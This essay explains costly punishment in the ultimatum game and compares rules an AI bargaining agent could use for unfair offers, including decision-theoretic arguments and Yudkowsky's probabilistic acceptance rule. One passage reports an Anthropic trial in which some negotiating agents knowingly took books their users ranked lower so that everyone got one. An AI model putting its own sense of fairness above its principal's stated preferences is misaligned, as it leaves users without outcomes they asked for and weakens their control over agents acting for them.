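# When an AI agent should pay to punish an unfair offer

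## The ultimatum game and the cost of refusing

In economics and game theory, costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's. A seller may be doing this when they refuse a sale because the buyer tried to take nearly all the benefit. Economists often study this behaviour with the ultimatum game, in which one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the money is split as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing.

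The game is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies now build AI agents, programs that act for a person or organisation (the agent's principal), and some of these agents bargain. A bargaining agent will eventually receive an offer that is unfair but better than nothing. It can take the money, or it can refuse so that the other side loses too. Refusing can be a way to defend fair dealing or to pressure people into unfair concessions, and the two may look the same to an outside observer.

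The German economist Werner Güth began the experiments after the organisers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists gave him 1,000 German marks for experiments in September 1977, as Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. He wanted the simplest model of bargaining he could find, with one offer and no haggling. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the results, and researchers have since run thousands of variations.

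### A $10 split with an offer of $2

Two strangers play the game once, and the responder cannot make a counteroffer. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2. If the responder accepts, she gets $2 and the proposer gets $8. If she rejects, both get $0, so rejecting costs her $2 and the proposer $8. More generally, with a sum *c* and an offer *x*, the proposer gets *c* − *x* and the responder gets *x* if she accepts, and both get zero if she rejects.

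The no-deal outcome is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is zero for both, which is unusual outside the laboratory. *Ultimatum Game*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more ordinary case. A seller has the only used car for sale in town, and it is worth $5,000 to him. The only buyer in town values it at $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, with $3,000 of gains to divide. If the buyer refuses to go above $5,600, the seller's share of the gains is $600, a fifth, just as $2 is a fifth of $10. If he turns that price down, he keeps his car, the buyer keeps her money, and neither gets any of the $3,000.

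If a second buyer would pay $5,700, the seller has an outside option, meaning something he can get elsewhere by refusing the deal, and he turns down $5,600 because he can make more from the other buyer. Refusing is costly punishment only if the offer beats everything else the agent could get and the refusal hurts the other side. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes a variant called the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his $8 even if the responder rejects her $2. A responder who rejects the offer gives up $2 in protest without punishing the proposer.

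### Why backward induction predicts acceptance

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction. They work out what a player would do at the last decision, then use that answer to work out the decision before it.

The responder decides last, so refusing a $2 offer can't get her a larger one. She gets either $2 or nothing, and if she cares only about money, she accepts. She would accept $1 or even one cent for the same reason, and would be indifferent between accepting and refusing only if the offer were zero.

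The proposer knows that the responder will accept any positive amount, so he offers as little as he can. If the players deal in whole dollars, he offers $1, or even $0 if he expects her to accept when she has nothing to gain either way. An offer of $2 is generous by this standard. Osborne treats money as infinitely divisible and finds that the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts. If she refused only zero, the proposer would have no best offer, since he could always do better by halving any positive offer.

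This solution is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best available at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Without that last condition, as Güth and Kocher point out, any division of the money can be an equilibrium. For example, if a responder's rule is to accept $5 or more and reject anything less, the proposer's best reply is to offer $5. She accepts, and her rule costs her nothing because she never has to reject an offer. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because, if he offered $2 anyway, she would do better to break her rule and take the money.

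Whether it makes sense to reject a low offer depends a good deal on whether one judges the single act or the policy behind it. A policy is a rule, adopted before any offer arrives, that sets the agent's response to every possible offer. Rejecting $2 loses the responder $2, but a policy of rejecting such offers might be why the proposer offers $5, provided he knows about the policy beforehand and believes she will stick to it.

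One way for a responder to convince the proposer that she will refuse a low offer is commitment, a binding restriction on her own later choices that others can see or predict. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does, and shows the seller the contract. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller knows it. A responder could do the same. If she had to forfeit $4 for accepting anything under $5, accepting an offer of $2 would leave her $2 worse off than refusing, so backward induction would predict that she refuses.

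Both sides can commit to an offer, which can cause bargaining to fail. Schelling describes two people who bargain by letter, each sending a binding final offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one. In the ultimatum game, the rules determine in advance who commits first, because only the proposer can make an offer and the responder can only accept or reject it. Osborne attributes the lopsided result to this structure and notes that counteroffers can make the outcome less extreme.

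The prediction also depends on the assumption that the responder cares only about money. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game* drops this assumption. In its model, the social norm is an even split, and a responder gets satisfaction from rejecting a mean offer in proportion to how far it falls short of that norm. For a $10 sum and an offer *y* below $5, her satisfaction from rejecting is *R*(5 − *y*), where *R* measures how much she minds. She rejects if this exceeds *y*, which happens when the offer is below 5*R*/(1 + *R*). She therefore rejects $2 if *R* is greater than two thirds. She needs no policy or commitment to do so, because she prefers rejecting the offer to having the $2. Human players do often reject offers of this size, though not necessarily for this reason. An AI agent's *R* is partly a design decision, since its developers could try to give it a taste for rejecting mean offers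 or try to leave that taste out.

### Alice, Bob and the button

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a second case that has a similar structure but feels very different. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| What happens | The player who can do harm | The other player |
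|---|---|---|
| Responder accepts $2 | Responder: $2 | Proposer: $8 |
| Responder rejects $2 | Responder: $0 | Proposer: $0 |
| Bob pays Alice | Alice: $11,000 | Bob: $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | Alice: $9,500 | Bob: $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | Alice: $10,000 | Bob: $10,000 |

Both the responder and Alice can make a threat. From here on, a threat means an announced or predictable act that depends on what the other side does and would leave that side worse off. Calling an act a threat doesn't imply blame. A responder with a known policy of rejecting $2 is making a threat, and so is a union that will strike over a few cents an hour.

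Carrying out either threat costs the person who made it money, but it costs the other side more. The responder destroys $4 of the proposer's money for each dollar she gives up, and Alice destroys $20 of Bob's. Neither has any reason to go through with it once the threat has failed. If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button only makes Alice $500 poorer, so backward induction predicts that she won't press it and that Bob, foreseeing this, will keep his money. By the same argument, the responder should take the $2. A policy or a commitment could make either threat believable. If the other side then gives way, the threat costs nothing. *Credible Commitments* contrasts this with promises, which cost the person making them only when they succeed.

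*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that, on payoffs alone, extortion is equivalent to bargaining over gains from trade. In the worst outcome, Alice has pressed the button and has $9,500, while Bob has nothing. If Bob pays instead, Alice is $1,500 better off and Bob is $9,000 better off, a total gain of $10,500. Measured from that worst outcome, Alice is asking for one seventh of the gains, a far more generous split than $8 and $2.

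Almost nobody would see it this way, because Bob had $10,000 before Alice came along. The disagreement is about the baseline (or default), the outcome we compare an act against to decide whether it harms someone or merely withholds a benefit. Extortion is threatening to push someone below the baseline solely to win a concession. Alice clearly fits this definition, because her only use for the button is to get $1,000 out of Bob. The responder doesn't seem to fit it, because the proposer never had the $8 and could get it only with her agreement. If she refuses, he is back where he started.

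People also have a practical reason for treating extortion and bargaining differently, which may be the main one, according to the essay. If Bob pays, others learn that threatening people like him is profitable. A successful bargain doesn't encourage threats, and if anything encourages more trade. Most people would lose if extortion became more common, so they condemn the whole practice. They are much more tolerant of retaliation against harmful or uncooperative acts, even though it also makes both sides poorer, because the prospect of it can keep people cooperative. The essay gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, carrying out her threat will cost her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob would then be engaging in costly punishment, and few people would call him an extortionist.

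The responder who rejects $2 would like to be in Bob's position, responding to a wrong that the other side committed first. Whether she is depends on her fair share, the part of the gains that her own standard of fairness assigns to her, and the proposer may have a different standard. The baseline is also uncertain. One definition the essay considers is what a person would have done if she were simply maximising her own payoff. A responder who did that would accept the $2, so measured against this baseline, her refusal reduces the proposer's payoff from $8 to nothing.

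### What an agent needs a rule for

EconPort's *Ultimatum Game* lists real negotiations whose final stage resembles the game, including a firm's last contract offer to a union, the closing offer on a new car and trade talks between two countries. Software already handles some similar bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum's agents, which run on large language models, to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers.

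Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a smaller trial with real belongings. Agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold for 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in practice. The agents had real surplus to bargain over, since the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when a stronger model sold it and $38 when a weaker one did. Anthropic also says that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

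Anthropic has apparently not settled how a negotiating agent should behave. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company is consulting law firms on how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), another account of the same report, adds that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. It also describes a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books. Some of the more cooperative agents put fairness ahead of their users' preferences, knowingly taking books that ranked lower on their user's list so that every participant would get one.

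An agent that negotiates a price, a contract or a share of resources needs a rule for responding to offers that are unfair but better than no deal. It could accept any such offer. It could refuse low offers with a probability that rises as they fall further below the fair share, so that a proposer cannot expect to profit by offering less. Or it could leave fairness unenforced and try to reduce the losses from conflict when bargaining fails.

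Research on making conflict less harmful uses two further terms. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats towards something the agent's principal can lose without harm. An agent acting for Bob might come to care about a worthless token as much as it cares about his $10,000, in the hope that Alice would threaten the token instead.

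## The case for accepting any gain

If the two players will never meet again and nobody else will learn what happened, a responder who refuses $2 only destroys $10 that the two of them could have shared. Someone can agree that the offer is insulting, and even that the proposer deserves to lose his $8, and still doubt that the responder should pay $2 to make that happen.

### Two decision theories, one answer

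Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed, given what she already knows. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, where the agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in them. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

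In the ultimatum game the two theories agree, because the responder can see the offer. On the causal analysis, the $2 is a fixed fact and accepting leaves her $2 richer. On the evidential analysis, a tendency to refuse might have been good news about the offer she was going to get, but she now knows what she got, and the only news left in a refusal is that she is $2 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Causal and evidential reasoners both take the extra $1,000 once they can see the million. (Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a mistake, and they reject both theories.)

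An evidential reasoner's answer depends on when she decides. Suppose the proposer is good at predicting responders and has sealed his offer in an envelope. She must write down her minimum before opening it. Writing "$5" would be evidence that the envelope holds $5, so she might well write it. If she opens the envelope first and finds $2, she accepts. She would therefore do better not to look, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold in the transparent-box case. A causal reasoner would have no reason to want a blindfold here, because what she writes doesn't change what is in the envelope.

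One can also argue for acceptance without settling which decision theory is right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one that brings the most. A responder who cares only about money and plays once knows that accepting brings $2 and rejecting brings nothing, so by this principle she should accept.

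Announcing in advance that she will refuse anything under $5 wouldn't help the responder. The announcement doesn't change her payoffs, so if offered $2, she would still do better to take it. Her threat is therefore not subgame perfect, and a proposer who knows how she reasons will ignore it.

### When refusing pays for itself

She should still refuse $2 if she has a better outside option. Even a 50% chance of $5 elsewhere counts as one, since it is worth $2.50 on average. Refusing can also make sense when she has no better option today, if it would improve the offers she gets later, either from the same proposer or from others who hear about it. That refusal costs her $2 now, so it is worthwhile only if it raises her later offers by more than $2 in present value.

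To make this precise, let *x* be the offer she refuses and *g* the amount by which a proposer who knows about the refusal raises his offer, compared with what he would have offered had she accepted. Let *m* be the chance, after each bargain, that there will be another, and *k* the chance that the proposer in any later bargain knows what she did. For a repeat customer *k* is close to 1, and for a stranger it may be close to 0. Finally, let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received at the next bargain. The next bargain adds *δmkg* to the value of refusing, the one after it adds (*δm*)²*kg*, and so on. Adding up the series, she should refuse if

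*kg* × *δm* / (1 − *δm*) > *x*.

Suppose a refusal would raise later offers from $2 to $5, so that *g* is $3, and *δ* is 0.95.

| Chance of another bargain (*m*) | Value of refusing $2 if every later proposer knows | Chance of being known (*k*) needed for refusing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Never pays |
| 0.4 | $1.84 | Never pays |
| 0.6 | $3.98 | 50% |
| 0.8 | $9.50 | 21% |
| 0.95 | $27.77 | 7% |

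An agent that bargains often in a market where people talk to each other should therefore refuse many low offers, for reasons unrelated to fairness. But the table probably overstates the benefit of refusing, because it assumes that one refusal raises offers permanently. If she has to refuse every few rounds to keep her reputation, she loses the $2 each time. The value of *g* also depends on how proposers respond to refusals, which experimenters have tried to measure.

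A known final round also removes the reason to refuse. If both sides know that the tenth bargain is the last, refusing then can't improve any later offer, so she accepts whatever she's offered. Both can foresee this, so refusing in the ninth round won't get her a better offer in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The formula avoids this problem because it always includes some chance of another bargain.

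### How a taste for refusing could evolve

People turn down low offers even in one-off games. In the experiments reviewed in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the sum. If refusing always costs money, natural selection or imitation of successful people should have removed the habit. Nowak and his co-authors built a model to find out when the habit would survive.

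In the simplest version of the game, there are only two possible offers, say $4 and $2 out of $10, and everyone plays both roles. Some players offer $2 and accept $2. "Fair" players offer $4 and refuse anything less. "Soft" players offer $4 but would accept $2. When everyone offers $4, fair and soft players earn the same, so their shares of the population drift at random. Once soft players become common enough, offering $2 earns more than offering $4, and low offers become the norm.

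The drift stops if players who normally offer $4 sometimes discover that a responder is soft and offer her a bit less, because soft players then earn less than fair ones. The population can still settle at either low or fair offers, but it reaches fair offers from a wider range of starting points.

Nowak and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players who could choose any offer and any minimum. Each played about 50 rounds in each role per generation and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. Offers and minimums fell nearly to zero when nobody heard about past deals, but rose to nearly half the sum when enough players heard about each accepted offer.

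However, the even split comes partly from the model's assumption that no player demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that without this restriction, responders would end up with almost everything if proposers knew every responder's minimum. Reputation raises responders' minimums in this model, and when proposers are well informed, the restriction keeps those minimums from exceeding half.

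A rival explanation is that refusals are mistakes that cost responders little, so selection is slow to remove them. Refusing €1 out of €10 costs the responder €1, while a proposer who offers €1 when €2 would have been accepted loses €8. If errors keep entering the population, proposers have good reason to leave a safety margin, so offers rise. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, re-examined two well-known models of this kind and found that most of the effect came from how the models introduced new strategies. Each mutant's minimum acceptable offer was a random number between zero and the whole sum, so mutants' minimums averaged half the sum and pulled up the population's average. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let minimums change only in small steps, offers and minimums dropped substantially.

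If refusing is only ever a mistake, the lowest offer people will accept should most often be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. But in eight pooled experiments, fewer people had minimums below a quarter of the sum than between a quarter and a half. This seems to me fairly strong evidence against the error models, because a modeller can add noise until the average matches the data, but that won't correct the shape of the distribution.

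Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment is the better explanation. In their model, a proposer knows the responder's minimum with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a standard offer. As that probability rises, so do minimums, because tougher responders get better offers when proposers recognise them. Standard offers rise too, since a proposer who doesn't know the responder's minimum still risks a refusal. Recognition doesn't have to be frequent or perfect. The model treats its probability as fixed, though, while in life tough responders would try to make their minimums known and soft ones would try to hide theirs.

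### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

In these models, whether a responder has any reason to refuse depends on how proposers get their information. In the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, proposers learn from past deals. Accepting $2 creates a record that lowers later offers, so a responder who refuses can earn back the $2 through higher offers later. This is the same reputation calculation, with *k* above zero, and a responder who cared only about money could refuse.

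Akdeniz and van Veelen's model also covers proposers who recognise a tough responder by other means, such as her manner. In that case, refusing lowers her fitness, though being the sort of person who refuses raises it. A woman who turns down $2 from a stranger may well have inherited her anger from ancestors who got better offers because of it, but it doesn't get her any money today. Selection also favours whatever traits spread, and these need not serve what she wants.

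The responder may prefer refusing to having the $2, as in the CORE Econ model, where responders get satisfaction from rejecting mean offers. Causal and evidential decision theory both take her preferences as given, so both recommend refusing if her feelings are strong enough. The case for accepting any gain is therefore about agents whose only stake is the money.

### The responder who is known to accept anything

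The obvious objection is that an agent who accepts any gain will do badly, because a proposer who knows this will offer her almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares support the objection with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential reasoners both see no point in paying once they reach the city. They know this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. Both would gladly have bound themselves to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Agents who follow their theory, a form of logical decision theory, behave this way.

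Defenders of acceptance reply that this argument treats two choices as one. Committing to refuse before an offer is made can be an excellent idea, because it can change the offer. Refusing afterwards is a separate act with separate consequences. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the distinction against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit imagines being stranded on an island with a man who tries to enslave him with threats. Parfit sensibly makes himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for Parfit to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks this would plainly be irrational, however wise it was to acquire the disposition.

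The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar argument about someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. This person has already been blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," even though people who never pay are rarely blackmailed. Similarly, a responder who has been offered $2 can't choose a $5 offer instead.

These examples are convincing largely because so much is lost. Dying over a coconut seems mad, while giving up $2 to stick to a policy that usually brings in $5 doesn't, although the two choices have the same structure. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

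The two sides are closer in practice, because a causal reasoner who expects to play the ultimatum game should look for a way to commit herself in advance to refusing unfair offers. Schelling's enforceable bet would let her do this without any new theory of rationality. Someone designing a bargaining agent could get the same result by changing the agent's preferences. Schwarz says he would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others, and notes that one with "a vengeful streak" would rarely face blackmail. Either approach works only if proposers know about it before they make their offers.

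*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on this dispute, goes further and recommends committing now to do whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. Someone who managed this would act much as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend but could still call some of those acts irrational. It is hard to make such a commitment binding, though, and a resolution that she can drop on seeing the $2 is no better than the announcement that the proposer ignored.

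Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on commitments because binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and some offers arrive before anyone has thought to do it. They also find it odd that, by causal decision theory's own standards, an agent should stop using the theory for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence and would have the responder take the $2 in this game, then bind herself before the next one.

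## The case for refusing according to how unfair the offer is

A responder who couldn't commit herself in advance can still consider why the proposer offered only $2. If he offered so little because he worked out that she would accept, her way of deciding has already cost her money. Under logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's, she should take this into account when she decides, even though he has already made the offer.

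### Choosing a policy that others can predict

In the terms of *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and not which physical act would. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* turns this into a formula. The agent considers each policy *π* she might follow and picks the one with the highest value of

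Σ *U*(*o*) × P(*o*, given that her procedure outputs *π*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and *U*(*o*) is how much she values each. She then does whatever that policy prescribes for the offer in front of her.

If the proposer wants only money and can predict what the responder will do, the responder gets $5 with a policy of refusing anything less, but only $1 with a policy of accepting anything. She therefore chooses the first policy and sticks to it even if she is offered $2, which a causal reasoner would accept.

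This works even if the two players think differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes cases where two agents run similar decision procedures from what it calls predictive dilemmas, where one agent bases a decision on an analysis of the other's procedure. A proposer who tries to predict what the responder will accept is in a predictive dilemma, as are most people who bargain.

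Nothing so far singles out $5. Against a proposer who predicts her perfectly and will take any gain, the responder does best by refusing everything under $9, and Yudkowsky agrees that a logical decision theorist would get $9 from a causal or evidential one. The problem is harder when the proposer also chooses a policy, because he doesn't want a policy of handing over $9 to anyone who insists on it. Each side wants the other to adapt, and Yudkowsky notes that nobody has derived a solution to this case from logical decision theory itself.

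The theory also has a gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that we can often imagine what would follow if every copy of a program gave a different output, but that nobody has a formal account of how to establish this from observation and experiment. So Yudkowsky's proposed rule for ultimatum games, which he designed to give good incentives among agents who can predict one another, is not a theorem of logical decision theory.

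### From a fair point to a roll of the dice

The idea first appeared in Yudkowsky's (2013) post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In the post, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

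| Bargain over four rounds | You | The other program |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect (no deal) | 8 | 8 |
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| You always cooperate and the other defects once | 9 | 14 |
| A compromise that wastes some of the gains | 10 | 11 |

Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, but the other program will agree only to (9, 14), which still gives you 1 more than no deal. Yudkowsky thinks it's obvious that you should refuse, because programs that can see you would accept (9, 14) will never offer you anything better.

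Suppose the other program sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that would reward it for having a self-serving standard. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other program gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you. You would then turn down (11, 13) and accept (10, 11), even though both of you prefer (11, 13). The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. Yudkowsky suggests preparing a series of fallback bargains, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each worse for both sides than the one before. If the other program has its own series, the two programs should reach a deal that both prefer to no deal.

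This deliberately gives up some of the available gains. Yudkowsky was responding to researcher Stuart Armstrong's proof that every bargaining method of a certain kind either allows some waste or gives agents a reason to misrepresent what they want.

The ultimatum game has no fallback bargains between the offered split and no deal. A reader commenting on the 2013 post noticed that you can get expected payoffs between the two by randomising. If you accept (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise defect throughout, you expect 10.4 and the other program expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what it would have got by agreeing with you.

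According to *Review: Planecrash*, Yudkowsky later put a version of this into *Planecrash*, a very long novel he wrote as forum posts with lintamande. Children in an invented society learn to divide 12 sweets. If another child proposes to keep seven and give you five, you accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. If the child proposes to keep eight and give you four, the probability is slightly below 6/8.

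Mikhail Samin brought the rule out of the novel and applied it to threats in general. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024), he remarks that the reader's 80% was slightly too high, because it left the other program indifferent between the two bargains. (Someone in the 2013 thread had already suggested leaving it with a little less than the fair amount.)

### The acceptance rule

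Take a sum of $10 and a responder who thinks her fair share is $5. If she accepts an offer of *x* with probability *p*, the proposer expects *p*(10 − *x*). Offering $5 gets him $5 for certain, so a lower offer is unprofitable as long as *p*(10 − *x*) is less than 5, or

*p* < 5/(10 − *x*).

She accepts $5 or more every time, and any lower offer with a probability just under this limit.

| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Average loss from refusals |
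|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0.83 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 0.71 | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 0.63 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 0.56 | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Yudkowsky raises 5/(10 − *x*) to the power 1.01 to keep the probability of acceptance below the limit. The proposer then earns an average of about $4.99, $4.98, $4.98 and $4.97 from offers of $4, $3, $2 and $1, so he earns slightly less with each lower offer.

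Other rules also make $5 the best offer. One of Samin's readers proposed accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered, so $4 would be accepted only 40% of the time and $1 only 10%. Samin replied that this works but rejects more offers than necessary, since 5/(10 − *x*) is the highest acceptance rate that doesn't reward low offers.

Refusing everything under $5 gives the same result as the graded rule if every proposer knows the policy and responds sensibly, because all of them offer $5 and nobody refuses anything. But if a proposer offers $4 anyway, refusing outright destroys all $10, while the graded rule destroys $1.67 on average.

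This means the graded rule can be worth adopting even if it changes fewer proposers' offers. For example, a responder might face proposers who would all offer $4 if she accepted everything. When she announces a policy, a fraction *f* of them raise their offers to $5 and the rest still offer $4. If she always refuses $4, she averages 5*f*, which beats $4 only if more than 80% of proposers raise their offers. Under the graded rule she averages 5*f* + 3.33(1 − *f*), which beats $4 if more than 40% do. For any low offer *x*, the graded rule needs to change the offers of only half as many proposers as flat refusal does.

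Scaling refusal to the unfairness of the offer also gives proposers less reason to change. With Yudkowsky's exponent, a proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 loses about one cent on average, whereas with flat refusal he loses $5. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the rule at work, complains that the rule lets over-optimistic proposers talk themselves into a low offer in the hope of getting lucky. The responder can discourage them by lowering her acceptance rates, but then she destroys more money when low offers are honest mistakes.

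### Chicken

Samin applies the same reasoning to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither swerves, both get −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

Suppose the other driver commits to going straight. The no-deal outcome is no longer zero, so the limit needs a more general form. Let *b* be what the other side gets if you give in, *d* what it gets if you don't, and *s* its fair payoff. You want *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* to be less than *s*, which means

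*p* < (*s* − *d*)/(*b* − *d*).

Here that is 102/105, or 97.1%, matching Samin's 97%. At 97%, the driver who made the threat expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss.

Samin correctly says that this policy does better than never giving in, which would mean a crash every time someone made such a threat. The comparison with always giving in is closer. A driver who always swerves gets −1 when threatened, while one who swerves 97% of the time gets −3.97 on average, which is 2.97 worse. When the policy works and the other driver agrees to toss a coin, she gets 2 instead of −1. The policy is therefore better than always swerving only if it persuades about half of the drivers who would otherwise have threatened her.

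The margin for error is also small. If the other driver would lose only 50 in a crash, the limit falls to 94.5%. Someone who still swerves 97% of the time then gives him an average of 3.35 for making the threat, well above his fair 2.

### Why a refusal is not meant as retaliation

In *Planecrash*, a teacher tells the children that the point is not to hit back harder at worse offers. A refused player understands that nobody is punishing him, because everyone follows the same rule and nobody gains by skewing their idea of what is fair in their own favor. The table partly supports this. The proposer's expected payoff barely changes as offers fall, even though the responder refuses more often, which can look like escalating anger. A responder who wanted revenge would push that payoff much further below $5.

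When the random draw results in a refusal, the responder gives up $4 and the proposer loses $6. That is costly punishment by the definition used here, whatever her intention. The claim that she isn't retaliating is based on how she chooses the probability of refusing. She refuses just often enough to remove the profit from a low offer, and she would use the same probability if she knew the proposer had made an honest mistake.

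The main reason for the graded rule is that players make honest mistakes about what is fair. If one player thinks $5 is fair, the other thinks $4.99 is, and both refuse anything less than their own standard, they get nothing. Under the graded rule, a responder who wants $5 refuses an offer of $4.99 about once in 500 times.

A proposer may sincerely believe that he should get $6 and the responder should get $4. If he knows her rule and wants only money, he still offers $5, because he expects to make slightly more that way than by offering $4. If he sticks to his standard, or doesn't know hers, he offers $4 and she refuses one time in six. He then expects $5 and she expects $3.33, so together they lose an average of $1.67 to the disagreement.

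He can reduce this loss by applying the same rule himself. He thinks a responder who holds out for $5 is asking too much, and he doesn't want her to profit from it. Suppose he offers her $5 with 40% probability and $4 otherwise. She expects 0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $3.33 = $4, which is what he thinks she deserves. He expects $5, which is what she thinks he deserves. The deal now falls through only one time in ten.

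The same method works when refusing leaves both sides with something. In one of Arbital's examples, two players of a three-round prisoner's dilemma get $3 each without a deal. One honestly thinks he should get $7 from cooperating, and the other thinks he should get $6. She goes along with his plan 74% of the time and otherwise defects in every round, so his expected payoff is $5.96, just under the $6 she considers fair. Her expected payoff is $3.74, compared with $4 if she always agreed.

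All this assumes that the players keep their standards. The children in the novel are supposed to play until they agree on what is fair and refusals become rare. But a commenter on Samin's post observed that a player who revises her standard whenever others refuse her can be pushed into accepting less. Samin answered that adults dealing with strangers probably shouldn't revise their standards at all. The commenter worried that real negotiations involve many more dimensions than a $10 split, so standards could differ widely. If nobody revises them, the losses might be almost as bad as those from never giving in.

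### Armstrong's rule without a penalty

Armstrong replied to the 2013 post with a simpler proposal. Each player names the outcome they consider fair, and each then receives what the other assigned to them. In the $10 example, the responder thinks the proposer should get $5, and the proposer thinks the responder should get $4. They receive those amounts, and the remaining $1 goes to waste. They averaged the same amounts above when both randomised, but here they get them every time.

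This is better for both players than Yudkowsky's series of worsening bargains. It also removes any direct gain from a self-serving standard, because your standard determines only the other player's payoff. Another commenter objected that this gives the proposer no incentive to cooperate with the responder, since he gets $5 whether he assigns her $4 or nothing. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents who look after themselves first and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Against a pirate, Armstrong's rule could leave the responder with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer loses a little more with each step away from her fair point, and even a tiny loss is enough to deter a pirate.

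I think the commenter is right, at least between strangers. People make mistakes and bear grudges, and a rule they can abuse without losing anything depends entirely on their goodwill. But the penalty also falls on people who honestly disagree, so it should be small. Some participants in the thread expected that agents who could read and trust each other's code would reduce the penalty almost to zero, which would return them to Armstrong's outcome.

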